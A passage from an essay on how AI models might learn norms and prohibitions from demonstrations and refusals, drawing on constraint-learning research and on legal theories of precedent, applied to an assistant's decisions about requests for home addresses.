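The number λ is the penalty for a violation. It rises for as long as the policy violates the constraint more than the expert does, so the penalty eventually outweighs any reward the policy could gain from a violation.

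Kim and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, a policy that maximizes reward under at least one of the constraints found earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint by at most a small amount more than the expert does. That excess shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The expert needn't be optimal, but the true constraint must be among the candidates. The learner may still not find the true constraint, because two constraints that differ only in places the expert never visits may fit equally well.

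In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to move forward while obeying either a speed limit or a boundary on its position. The learner had 20 demonstrations of each and considered only constraints that were linear in speed or position. After ten rounds, the error in the estimated constraint had fallen from 0.052 to 0.000 for the boundary and from 0.249 to 0.006 for the speed limit. An adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method left errors of 0.311 for the boundary and 0.246 for the speed limit. The new policies earned more reward than the expert. They violated the boundary less often than the expert did, but the speed limit slightly more. This was a fairly easy test of recovery because there were so few candidate constraints.

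### Why one task forbids too much

The method can learn a far too broad constraint from demonstrations of a single task. Researchers commonly give the policy a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes it visit every reachable state at least occasionally. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert then forbids every state the expert didn't visit. For example, a robot trained only on demonstrations of making toast might learn a constraint against going near the sink.

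A demonstration of washing up corrects this, because the constraint has to permit what the expert does in both tasks. Kim and colleagues tested the idea on ten tasks, each with a different goal, in a maze whose walls the robot could walk through for a penalty. A learner trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then averaging the ten or taking their maximum didn't work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

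To identify a constraint completely, the learner needs as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. The constraint is a flat boundary in that space, and fixing such a boundary in d dimensions takes d independent points. Each expert policy must be optimal for its task, and the expert must have been able to achieve a higher reward without the constraint. No policy may be a mixture of the others. With four factors, the assistant can meet 16 kinds of request and either refuse or answer each one, so the learner would need 32 such experts. Adding the factor T would raise the number to 64.

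Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal, since an agent only needs to know the constraint in situations its tasks might lead to. If tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. For one-step decisions with 65,536 candidate norms, the bound in their proof comes to about 3,000 tasks for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of candidates adds about 140 tasks, while halving the permitted error quadruples the total. However, the guarantee only concerns the average over tasks from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover new kinds of tasks, and a harm that arises in one task out of 10,000 barely affects the average.

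The learner can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner selects start and goal points close to the suspected boundary, so that the next demonstration is likely to touch it.

Another remedy is to forbid only the undemonstrated states that the expert had a reason to visit. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a known reference controller to identify which states the expert avoided for safety, whereas an earlier method labelled everything around the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulate small changes to the expert's actions and treat those that would have scored higher as violations.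 They prove that this inference is valid if the expert does as well as the constraint permits, the simulation is accurate, and the score includes what the agent can still achieve afterwards. Even then, the learner knows only that at least one step in the altered stretch was forbidden.

The method did well in simulation. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is perfect. The main competing method, which had extra data that could include violations, averaged 0.425. In five robot tasks, policies trained with the learned constraint committed between 34.6% and 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with the competitor's. But Zhang and colleagues assume they know the task reward, and the simulated alternatives get worse if their model of the robot is poor away from the demonstrations.

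### Staying within mixtures of safe behaviour

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, do without the task reward by restricting the learner much more. They describe each demonstrated policy by its average features and let the learner use only mixtures of these policies. Suppose one driver spends 2 minutes per trip close to pedestrians and 8 minutes at high speed, while another spends 6 and 2. A learner that copies each driver on half its trips averages 4 minutes close to pedestrians and 5 at high speed. If the true constraint limits some weighted sum of the features and both drivers stay within the limit, their average must too. The learner doesn't need to know the weights, the limit or the drivers' goals.

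No policy outside the mixtures is certain to be safe, because some limit on a weighted sum of the features would permit every demonstration but forbid that policy. This applies even to a driver who averages 2 on each feature, and so looks safer than either demonstrator. A rule that three times the first feature plus twice the second must be at least 22 would permit both demonstrators and exclude this driver. The rule is absurd, but the learner can reject it only with prior information that both features are bad.

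Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only repeat what experts have done and may therefore perform very poorly on a new task. Their own learner can find new behaviour, but it needs the task reward and a suitable set of candidate constraints, and it may violate any prohibition that its tasks didn't reveal. If refusing is always permissible and the features count the answers given to each combination of factors, a learner restricted to mixtures refuses both open requests, {P,L} and {T,L}, because no demonstration contains an answer to either. A learner following any of the five simple rules consistent with the three decisions would answer {T,L}.

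Lindner and colleagues prove that pooling the demonstrations and inferring one penalty to add to every task's reward can fail. For example, a penalty of 5 for breaking a plate deters a robot that would gain 3 by hurrying but not one that would gain 8. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the penalty weight λ separately for each task.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) score each action by both its expected reward and the estimated safety of the resulting states. This lets the learner pursue promising behaviour without treating every unfamiliar state as off limits, but it may take some unsafe steps.

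### Failure that can no longer be avoided

Even with good coverage, the learner may recover something other than the prohibition the demonstrator had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the learner recovers the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which control theorists call a backward reachable tube. This set includes the failures themselves and usually many other states.

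Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A careful driver at that speed never gets closer than 40 metres, even though they only want to avoid hitting the wall. A driver who thought it was forbidden to be closer than 40 metres at that speed would keep the same distance, so an observer can't tell from demonstrations which rule a driver is following.

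The proof compares how often the expert and an unconstrained policy visit each state. When both receive a bonus for varied behavior, the unconstrained policy visits every state, and the expert visits every state that is still safe. The states the expert never visits are exactly those where a crash has become unavoidable, and the learner marks them as forbidden. Demonstrations of many tasks can provide similar coverage when no single expert behaves this variedly.

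To test this, Qadri and colleagues applied Kim and colleagues' method to about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, both for an agile car and for one with less than half its range of control. The learned region was close to the obstacle itself for the agile car and noticeably larger for the less agile one. In both cases it resembled the unavoidable-failure region they had computed separately. Earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which may be why their learned constraints looked like the failures themselves.

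The constraint therefore depends on what the demonstrator could do. A car whose brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second can stop from 20 metres per second in 25 metres. If it uses the constraint learned from the weaker car, it stays 40 metres away, which is farther than it needs to. Giving the weaker car the stronger car's constraint can be dangerous, because that constraint permits a distance of 30 metres at 20 metres per second, where the weaker car can no longer stop in time. In Qadri and colleagues' analysis, the weaker car remains safe because it plans its whole route to avoid the forbidden region. A filter that checked only the car's present state would let it continue towards the wall.

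One proposal is to collect demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learn a constraint from each, and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. If the systems vary enough, the remaining states should approximate the failures themselves.

Refusals may depend on ability in the same way. An annotator who can't check whether someone really has court papers to serve might refuse to give that person an address. An assistant with access to court records could sometimes give the address safely, but if it learned from the annotator's refusals, it would learn to refuse even then.

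### What an explicit refusal adds

Avoidance can be evidence of a prohibition only if the demonstrator chose the situations. A driver could have taken any road, so an unused shortcut may be prohibited. An annotator only decides whether to answer or refuse the requests that arrive. Nobody asked {P,L}, so a learner that treated it as avoided would mistake a gap in the data for a prohibition.

A refusal shows that the demonstrator considered a particular request and declined it, so the learner doesn't have to work out which better-scoring alternatives were available. The learner still has to assume that the demonstrator refused for safety reasons and not for lack of an answer. It also has to find which factors mattered. The refusal of {P,H,L} left five possible rules, even with two permitted requests to compare.

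Robotics researchers face a version of this problem when someone labels a whole run as bad without saying which action made it bad. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses labels on whole runs to train a model that predicts which individual actions are risky. *OSIL* (2026), by the same researchers, combines a few runs marked as unsafe, such as drives through red lights, with many unlabelled runs that vary in safety. It trains a model to give each run a total penalty, then uses the Boltzmann rule to convert the penalties of a marked run and an unlabelled run into the probability that the marked run is worse.

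Training raises this probability over many pairs. The comparison works because the unlabelled runs are safer on average than the marked ones, although some are just as dangerous. The learner then imitates the unlabelled runs while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Across speed-limit and navigation tasks, this method did nearly 2.8 times better than the best competing method. It doesn't need a known task reward, but it assumes that the unlabelled runs perform the task well.

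Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply constraint learning to text that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They represent a text by a list of features f, computed from a language model's internal activity, and learn several limits of the form

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ

Each φₖ is a set of weights and each ξₖ is a threshold. A text counts as safe only if it satisfies every limit, so being well within one can't make up for breaking another. On a collection of sentences covering 14 kinds of harm, raising the number of limits from 1 to 40 improved average accuracy from 76.8% to 82.5% for one 8-billion-parameter model. Although the training data didn't specify which kind of harm each sentence involved, one limit came to respond mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

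In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) re-expressed a newer model's internal activity as a sparse set of features, then trained separate limits for each kind of harm. Two limits were usually enough, and accuracy ranged from 95% for misinformation to 99% for drugs.

Chen and colleagues took inspiration from Lindner and colleagues, but they also learn from unsafe examples, which changes how the system treats unfamiliar requests. A learner that accepts only mixtures of the demonstrations excludes anything outside them. Limits fitted between safe and unsafe examples also apply where there are no examples of either kind, so an unseen harm that breaks none of the limits counts as safe. The accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because the test and training sentences covered the same 14 kinds of harm.

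## How do lawyers extract a rule from a decided case?

A label of "refused" gives a learner the outcome of a decision without the reason for it. Judges usually give their reasons at length, which makes extracting a rule easier in some ways. But lawyers have argued for over a century about how to get from a judgment to its *ratio decidendi*, the ruling that binds later courts, and some doubt that a single case has just one.

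The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most court decisions set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only what happened. Even when the law is in dispute and a judge writes out the ratio, later courts are not bound by its exact words the way they are by a statute's.

There are good reasons for this freedom. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* points out that a judge's stated rule may be too wide or too narrow, that a judgment may contain no rule at all, and that several appeal judges may state unrelated rules. Lücke (1989) gives examples in *Ratio Decidendi*. The judgment in *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864) is a single sentence in favour of the defendants, yet generations of lawyers have debated what it is a precedent for. In 1867 a court held a bank liable for an employee's fraud, under a rule that required the employee to have acted for his employer's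 benefit. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later dropped that condition and held an employer liable for an employee who had cheated for his own gain.

So later readers have to construct the ratio, and lawyers have devised tests to help them do it.

### Reversing the proposition

One well-known test comes from an American textbook, Wambaugh's *The Study of Cases* (1894). The reader writes down the supposed rule, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision. If it could, the case is not a precedent for that rule.

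The test works well on *Mullen v Barr*, a Scottish case of 1929 about ginger beer with a mouse in it. The consumers lost, and two of the judges thought that the manufacturer would not have been liable even if it had been careless, because it had no contract with them. When *Donoghue v Stevenson*, about a snail in ginger beer, came before the same court, the majority followed *Mullen* and dismissed the claim. Lord Hunter dissented. According to the Scottish report of the House of Lords' decision in *Donoghue* (1932), he felt free to do so because *Mullen* had actually been decided on the ground that the consumers had not proved negligence. If he was right, Wambaugh's test supports him. The consumers in *Mullen* would have lost for lack of proof even if manufacturers owed them a duty of care, so the case is not a precedent for the absence of a duty.

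The test breaks down when a decision has two sufficient grounds. If the whole court in *Mullen* had held both that there was no duty and that nobody had proved negligence, the claim would still fail if either proposition were reversed. Neither would pass the test, so the case would have no ratio. Decision 1 in the running example, the refusal to give a hostile asker a listed home address ({P,H,L}), may have the same problem, since P and H might each have been enough for refusal.

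The test also doesn't determine how broad a rule should be. Mrs Donoghue, who drank the ginger beer, won in the House of Lords. One possible rule is "every manufacturer of an article for human use owes its consumers a duty of care". If this is reversed to "no such manufacturer owes a duty", she loses, so the original rule passes. Narrower rules about drinks and wider rules about anything dangerous pass in the same way. But if the rule is reversed to "not every such manufacturer owes a duty", she can still win, because makers of ginger beer may be among those who do. Under this kind of reversal, every general rule fails and only a rule about her exact circumstances passes.

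### Choosing the material facts

In 1930, Arthur Goodhart started from the facts of the case instead of the judge's statement of the law. According to Lücke, Goodhart's theory holds that the ratio consists of the facts the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. In *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925), a mother died of shock after seeing a car accident that threatened her child, and her husband recovered damages. If the judge treated her relationship to the child as immaterial, the ratio also covers a passer-by who dies of shock at the same sight; otherwise, it covers only people with a similar relationship to the child.

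To apply Goodhart's test to decision 1, we need to identify which of P, H and L the annotator treated as material. An explanatory note could show this, but a stock refusal does not.

Even when judges give full reasons, which facts count as essential can depend on which judge one reads. Lord Thankerton, in the majority in *Donoghue*, thought the essential fact was that the manufacturer had sealed the drink so that nobody could examine it before it reached the consumer, and had thereby brought himself into a direct relationship with her. Lord Tomlin, who dissented, thought the sealed container only made carelessness easier to prove and had no bearing on whether there was a duty.

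Lücke thinks Goodhart was on the right track but finds the word "material" ambiguous. The mother's relationship to her child helped to justify the award in *Hambrook*, but a good general rule might not require such a relationship, since a court might think that passers-by should recover too. Goodhart would let the judge extend the ratio to passers-by by declaring the relationship immaterial, but Lücke thinks this amounts to legislating for a case that is not before the court. On Lücke's own version, a precedent binds only in cases at least as strong as the original. An award to a passer-by would therefore bind a court deciding a mother's case, but not the reverse.

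This limit is sensible, and formal models of precedent make it exact. But to apply it, a court must already know which facts make a case stronger. That is obvious for a mother and a passer-by, but the assistant doesn't know it for someone's daily movements pieced together from public posts (T).

Another difficulty is that a fact has to be described before anyone can call it material. In a trust law example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee wrongfully gives away property held for someone else. The recipient knows nothing of the wrong, but a court orders her to return the property because she didn't pay for it. It is true that she paid nothing, that she paid too little, and that she paid less than the best price on the open market, and any of these could be the material fact. If the next recipient paid a token sum, whether the precedent applies depends on which description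 the court chooses.

### From ginger beer to houses

The legal theorist Julius Stone turned this difficulty into a general objection, since lawyers can describe every fact in a case at several levels of generality. Lücke credits the underlying point to J. L. Montrose, who observed that a lawyer could treat the snail as that particular dead snail or as something harmful to drink, consume or use.

Each of the four descriptions of the ginger beer mentioned earlier brings further products under the rule:

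| Description of the ginger beer | Other products that the rule would cover |
|---|---|
| A beverage | Bottled beer |
| A consumable | Chocolates |
| An article for human use | Soap, ointment |
| Anything dangerous if carelessly made | Cars, perhaps houses |

The other facts can also be described more or less generally. The snail might count as a snail, a dead animal, a noxious substance or any defect. Mrs Donoghue might count as someone whose friend had bought her the drink, a consumer, or anyone who comes to harm. Four descriptions of the product, four of the snail and three of Mrs Donoghue already give 48 possible rules under which she wins.

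The House of Lords' judgments in *Donoghue v Stevenson* don't pick out one of the 48. Lord Atkin, in the leading judgment, concluded that a manufacturer owes a duty of care if he sells products in a form meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with no reasonable chance of anyone examining them on the way. His examples included soap and cleaning powder, and he said he was confining himself to articles of common household use. But he also stated a much wider principle, not limited to manufacturers, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours. By "neighbours" he meant anyone so closely and directly affected by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind. The headnote of the Scottish report, a short summary of the ruling, is narrower than either statement because it covers products "intended for human consumption", which would leave out soap.

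The two dissenting judges argued against any duty because they saw no point at which it would stop. Lord Buckmaster reasoned that if the maker of a drink owed a duty to consumers, so did the maker of every other article, and he saw no reason to exempt the builder of a house. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked. Lord Tomlin thought the duty would logically have to extend to every manufacturer or repairer of any article.

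Lord Atkin's reason limited how far his rule extended. The consumer depended on the manufacturer's care because nobody else could check the contents. That is as true of soap in a sealed packet as of a bottle of ginger beer. It may not be true of a car, which a buyer might inspect before someone else drives it, and Lord Atkin left the question of cars open. His reason therefore divides products by whether anyone can examine them, which none of the four descriptions in the table mentions. A learner choosing only among those descriptions could not have found his rule, however many outcomes it was given.

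A judge's reasons narrow the choice of rule without removing it, as Lord Atkin's judgment shows. He warned against stating the law more widely than necessary and wanted only the actual decision to carry authority, yet his neighbour principle is very wide. Stone called this freedom "leeways of choice" and thought it kept the law open to new values and circumstances. But Branting (2000), in *A Formal Model of Ratio Decidendi*, notes that a working system of precedent assumes lawyers can reach some consensus about what a case decided, even though scholars dispute whether the ratio exists.

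Whether there had been a snail turned out not to matter. The judges assumed that Mrs Donoghue's story was true in order to decide the point of law, and sent the case back for trial. One of the parties died before the trial, so nobody ever proved the story. An annotator's decision about an invented request could set a norm in the same way.

### What binds a later court?

Even when everyone agrees on the ratio, it is puzzling how a ruling can bind a later court that remains free to distinguish it. In the trust case, the ratio is that a person must return property if she (i) received trust property, (ii) received it in breach of trust and (iii) did not pay for it. Suppose a later recipient meets all three conditions but has used the property as security for a loan. A court may still let her keep the property because she relied on the gift.

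According to Joseph Raz, Larry Alexander, Frederick Schauer and others, a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. On this view, a court that distinguishes the trust case amends the rule by adding an exception for people who relied on the gift. The amended rule must keep conditions (i) to (iii) and still give the original result. This account fits the line lawyers draw between the ratio and remarks that don't bind.

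The rule account fits distinguishing less well. A lower court cannot overrule a higher one, but it can distinguish the higher court's decisions. On the rule account, this means that it can rewrite the higher court's rules as long as it only narrows them, and it is hard to see why anyone would give lower courts that power. Lawyers also don't usually think that a court changes the law when it distinguishes a case, because they regard the law as subject to such exceptions all along. Raz suggests that courts may make only the exceptions that the earlier court would have made, and Schauer proposes a presumption against distinguishing. Neither suggestion matches what courts do, since they often distinguish cases without asking about the earlier court's views and without apparent reluctance.

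Stephen Perry and Michael Moore argue that later courts are bound by the justification for the decision instead. Suppose that the court ordered the return of the gift because someone who gave nothing for it loses nothing by giving it back. This isn't true of the borrower, who may have to repay her loan, so the precedent doesn't apply to her. The principle account easily explains why courts distinguish cases and why judges spend far more effort on reasons than on the wording of a rule. In Moore's version, which is close to Ronald Dworkin's view, courts are bound by the set of principles that best fits and justifies past decisions as a whole, so they aren't confined to the reasoning in one judgment.

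But courts can also distinguish a case to which the original justification still applies, if a new consideration outweighs it. Moore's version can allow for this, because it draws on the justifications for the whole area of law. Neither version explains, however, why a court has to follow or distinguish a precedent only when the new facts fall within its ratio. If justifications were binding, courts would also have to extend a decision to every similar case that shared its justification, so analogies would bind them as precedents do. In practice, a court may decline an analogy because it finds the earlier reasoning unpersuasive. Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, observes that a case without a convincing rationale has no weight as an analogy. It may still bind later courts within its ratio.

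Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, holds his own view that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. In the trust case, the court decided that the reasons for returning the property outweighed everything on the recipient's side, including her good faith. A later court may distinguish the case on the ground that the borrower relied on the gift, which is a new fact, but not on the ground that she acted in good faith, since the first recipient also did and lost.

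Precedents that the later court believes to be wrong are difficult for Lamond, because if the balance of reasons never favoured the beneficiary, any small difference might seem enough to escape the decision. Lamond replies that the difference must strengthen the case against the earlier result. If the old case was about movable goods and the new one is about land, for instance, the court must follow the precedent unless land raises special considerations. Judges must therefore assess how much a new fact adds to an argument that they already think should have won, and Alexander doubts that they can generally make such comparisons.

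In *No Reasons*, McBride (2018) argues that Lamond misdescribes Raz and that the core of Lamond's account permits exactly the same decisions as Raz's. If so, whether we treat a precedent as a rule that courts may narrow or as a balance of reasons that they must respect affects how we explain a decision more than which decisions a court may reach.

The principle account makes a practical difference for the assistant. Suppose the ratio of decision 1 is "don't give a hostile asker someone's home address", and a hostile asker now requests a person's daily movements ({T,H}). Under the accounts of Raz and Lamond, the request falls outside the ratio, so decision 1 supports a refusal only by analogy. Under the principle account, the justification binds, so if the justification is that hostile people shouldn't learn where to find someone, the assistant has to refuse. The principle account therefore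 gives a precedent the most force over new features, but it does so by making something courts treat as optional binding.

### Following a decision that was wrong

All three accounts assume that a court must take a precedent seriously even when it disagrees with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which it was made, such as the quality of the judges and the time they had, are good reasons to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is. Common-law precedents have strong practical authority because they bind later courts even if they were mistaken under the law as it stood. In France, by contrast, courts officially justify their decisions by the written code alone, although lawyers constantly cite earlier cases to them.

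Burrows (2024) recounts that the House of Lords applied this doctrine to itself for most of the twentieth century until 1966, so only Parliament could change the result once the House had decided a point of law. Lord Atkin also gave the House's decisions special weight in *Donoghue*. He thought it would be a grave defect in the law to deny the consumer a remedy, and would have hesitated long before following any decision that did so, unless it had the authority of the House.

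Predictability is a better reason for courts to follow mistaken decisions than equal treatment or public expectation. Judges disagree and make errors, so people can plan their affairs more easily if they can work out from past cases what the next court will do. This justifies following some wrong decisions, but also giving some courts the power to overrule them. Equal treatment does not require repeating a mistake, since one person's bad luck is no reason to treat the next person badly. People's expectation that courts will follow earlier decisions is not enough either, because they are entitled to it only if courts already have a good reason for the practice.

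In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a demonstration has only theoretical authority. Suppose a learner starts with even odds on whether answering {L}, a harmless request for publicly listed information, is worth +1 or −1 to the annotator. It uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so it expects some mistakes. If it first sees a mistaken refusal, the probability of −1 rises to 73%. After nine answers to the same request, the probability falls to about 0.03%, and the learner in effect treats the refusal as a mistake. If the refusal were a binding precedent and the nine answers came from lower courts, the answers would be errors of law and would not count against the refusal at all.

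If the refusal was a mistake, treating it as a precedent also does more certain but more contained damage than treating it as evidence. A learner that treats it as evidence may lower its estimate of the value of public listing, which affects every request in which L appears, at least until better evidence arrives. A learner that treats it as a precedent must refuse {L}, but can answer if a new fact justifies a distinction, for example if the asker wants to correct an error in their own listing. It also need not extend the bad decision by analogy.

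Repetition makes the difference larger. When annotators refuse {L} to avoid blame from their managers, each further refusal reinforces the learner's mistake, whereas a court with the power to overrule could correct a whole line of decisions at once. Ordinary fine-tuning can neither discount nor overrule a bad example, so the developer has to find and remove it or train on enough contrary ones.

### Are a developer's labels evidence or authority?

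One could reply that this contrast misdescribes how developers train assistants. A developer is entitled to decide, within the law, how its product works, and it may do so through its labels, so the assistant doesn't have to guess its wishes from behaviour as it would a stranger's. For example, reasonable developers could disagree about whether an assistant should give strangers a listed home address. If a developer labels such requests "refuse", the label creates a policy that didn't exist before, and an assistant that dismissed the label as a mistake would be ignoring the developer's decision.

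The law of precedent gives this reply some support. Sometimes the law permits more than one outcome in a dispute, and the court's decision then changes the law without being wrong. Equal treatment is a good reason to follow such a decision, because otherwise people in similar situations would get different answers for no reason. Users of an assistant could likewise complain if it treated similar requests differently for no reason.

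But the reply works only for labels that are the developer's decisions. Most labels come from annotators who apply instructions to one request after another. An annotator who misreads a request doesn't change the developer's policy, any more than a clerk changes the law by filing a judgment under the wrong name. An annotator's label is evidence of what the developer decided, and an assistant can discount it when other evidence contradicts it. To treat some labels as binding, the assistant would need to know which ones settled an open question, who had the power to settle it, and whether anyone has since overruled them. A data set of requests and stock replies lacks this information, which courts keep on record.

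The developer's authority to set rules for the assistant, such as refusing requests for home addresses, also doesn't extend to facts, such as whether giving out an address will get someone hurt. If the developer labels a dangerous request "harmless", the label is false, and an assistant with good evidence of the danger has reason to report the error, even if it should leave the correction to the developer.

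The three recorded decisions may bind the assistant on home addresses and listed information, if the developer intended them to. Nobody has ruled on a timeline of a person's daily movements ({T,L}), so in that case the decisions are only evidence of what the developer cares about, and the assistant has to judge how far that concern extends.

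## How far does a precedent bind once it can be distinguished?

No two disputes are exactly alike, so if any difference could distinguish a precedent, no precedent would bind. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) develops two formal models of how much constraint is left. In the result model, a precedent binds only in cases that support its outcome at least as strongly as the original case did. In the reason model, which builds on Lamond's account, a precedent binds later courts to the ranking of reasons expressed in its ratio. Both models describe cases as lists of factors, so we can apply them directly to the assistant's three decisions.

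### The ranking in a decided case

Mullins represents a case by its facts X, its outcome s, and the court's reason R. X is a set of factors, and R contains one or more of the factors in X that favour the winner. In the case of the pet crocodile on the plane, X is {risk, restrained}, R is {risk}, and the airline wins.

By deciding for one side because of R, the court treats R as stronger than anything the other side had. Let U be a set of factors favouring the loser and V a set favouring the winner. The case then ranks V above U, written U < V, if

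U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the loser had all of U in that case, and V includes at least the court's reason.

A set of cases is inconsistent if it gives both U < V and V < U for some pair. Starting from a consistent set, a court may decide a new case for a particular reason only if adding that decision keeps the set consistent. If no reason available to one side passes this test, the court must decide for the other side.

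In this notation, the crocodile case gives {restrained} < {risk}. Letting the assistance dog on board because it was restrained would contradict this by adding the reverse ranking, but letting it on because it is an assistance animal adds only {risk} < {assistance}.

That ruling also binds later courts. Suppose the next passenger brings an assistance dog that poses the same risk but is not restrained. With only the crocodile case on record, a court could decide either way. After the ruling on the first dog, it has to find for the passenger, because by deciding for the airline it would rank the risk above the need for assistance. So a court that distinguishes one precedent creates another, which adds to the constraints on later courts.

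Under the result model, which leaves out R, a new case must go the same way as an old one if it has every factor that favoured the winner and no new factor for the loser. The case of the first assistance dog doesn't meet this condition, because being an assistance animal is a new factor for the passenger, so the court is free to decide either way. The court is also free in the case of the unrestrained dog, even after the first dog's owner has won, because restraint was a factor in that owner's favour and is missing from the new case.

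### The assistant's decisions as precedents

In the running example, a private home address (P) and a hostile asker (H) favor refusal, while public listing (L) and the need to serve court papers (A) favor answering. The reason for answering can only have been L in decision 2, where the facts were {L}, and A in decision 3, where they were {P,A}. The reason for refusing in decision 1, where the facts were {P,H,L}, could have been P, H, or the two together.

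Whether the assistant may answer the open request {P,L}, a stranger asking for a listed home address, depends on the reason for decision 1. If the reason was P, decision 1 gives {L} < {P}. The assistant could answer {P,L} only because of L, which would give {P} < {L} and contradict that ranking, so it has to refuse. If the reason was H, or P and H together, decision 1 doesn't rank P alone against L, and the assistant is free to answer or refuse. It is also free under the result model, because the new request lacks the hostility of the old one.

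We can count how many of the 16 combinations of factors each version settles:

| Reason for decision 1 | Combinations settled | {P,L} |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | Must refuse |
| H | 9 | Free |
| P and H together | 7 | Free |
| Not considered (result model) | 7 | Free |

Earlier, 64 norms fit the three decisions under the assumption that an extra factor never works against its own side. The result model settles exactly the seven combinations on which all 64 agree. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this connection. It treats a body of case law as a classifier, a function from facts to outcomes, and shows that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier that obeys the assumption about extra factors fits them. For the reason model, it replaces each case's facts with the court's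 reason and the factors on the losing side. So if Decision 1 rested on P, it has the same force as a refusal of {P,L}.

Even when the stated reason doesn't settle the outcome, it can also restrict how the assistant justifies its decision. Neither model settles {P,H,A}, a request for a home address from a hostile asker who has court papers to serve. The two weightings in the discussion of inverse reinforcement learning disagreed on this request. But decision 3 ranked the court papers (A) above the home address (P). Under the reason model, the assistant may therefore refuse because of the hostility, alone or together with the home address, but not because of the home address alone.

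### A factor that nobody has classified

The other open request, {T,L}, is for a person's daily movements, pieced together from public posts (T). If T counts for refusal, neither model settles the request. Decision 2 doesn't apply because T is a new factor for refusal, and decision 1 doesn't apply because the request involves neither P nor H.

That answer depends on someone having already put T on the side of refusal. The same three decisions have quite different effects if they don't:

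| Treatment of T | {T,L} | {P,H,L,T} |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for refusal | Free | Must refuse |
| Counts for answering | Must answer | Free |
| Left off the list of factors | Must answer | Must refuse |

If T counts for answering, {T,L} is an even stronger case for answering than {L} was. If T is missing from the list, {T,L} and {L} are identical. In {P,H,L,T}, a hostile asker wants a listed home address and the person's movements. Here T strengthens the case for refusal in the first row and lets the assistant distinguish decision 1 in the second.

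So the models take as given the list of factors and which side each one favours. A judge may find these easy to supply, since it is fairly obvious which party gains from the fact that a dog is an assistance animal. For a learner facing an unseen harm, working them out is most of the problem. An incomplete list can even be worse than having no precedents, because it can oblige the learner to give a harmful answer.

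The models also assume that a factor always favours the same side, but some facts about a request can favour either. A family relationship between the asker and the other person might favour answering if the asker is planning a reunion, and refusal if there has been violence at home. A developer could split the relationship into two factors, but only after noticing that it can favour both sides.

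### Changing the reason afterwards

A later court may avoid a precedent by saying that the decision also depended on a fact of the case that the earlier court did not rely on. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. For example, a court that doesn't want the unrestrained assistance dog on the plane can say that the first dog's owner won because the dog was an assistance animal *and* was restrained, so the precedent no longer covers the new case.

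Courts do avoid precedents by confining them to narrower facts. Under the old doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by confining earlier precedents to employees engaged in the same activity.

One could treat this as ordinary distinguishing by counting the absence of a leash as a factor for the airline. Mullins accepts that this works for the dog but gives two reasons why it doesn't work in general. A court may not know whether a factor was absent, and the absence of a factor may not help the other side. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, bribing a rival's employee counts against a company, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in its favor. An assistant would often face the first difficulty, because most requests don't reveal whether the asker is hostile.

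If courts may reinterpret precedents without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. Mullins's proof has three main steps:

1. A court can enlarge the reason for a decision until it includes every factor that favoured the winner. It can't go further, because the reason has to be true of the original facts.
2. Enlarging a reason never creates a contradiction. Any ranking that follows from the larger reason already followed from the smaller one, so the court only deletes rankings.
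3. Once every reason is as large as possible, a precedent binds only if the new case has all the winner's factors and no new factor for the loser. This is the condition in the result model.

In the running example, suppose decision 1 rested on P and the assistant reinterprets it as resting on P and H. The number of settled combinations falls from nine to seven, and {P,L} becomes open. The loss is much greater when the record is more detailed. Suppose a refusal involved ten factors in favour of refusing and the annotator gave one of them as the reason. As long as a new request has no new factor in favour of answering, that reason requires refusal in 512 of the 1,024 possible combinations of the ten factors. Under the most extreme reinterpretation, in which the reason becomes all ten factors together, refusal is required in only one combination.

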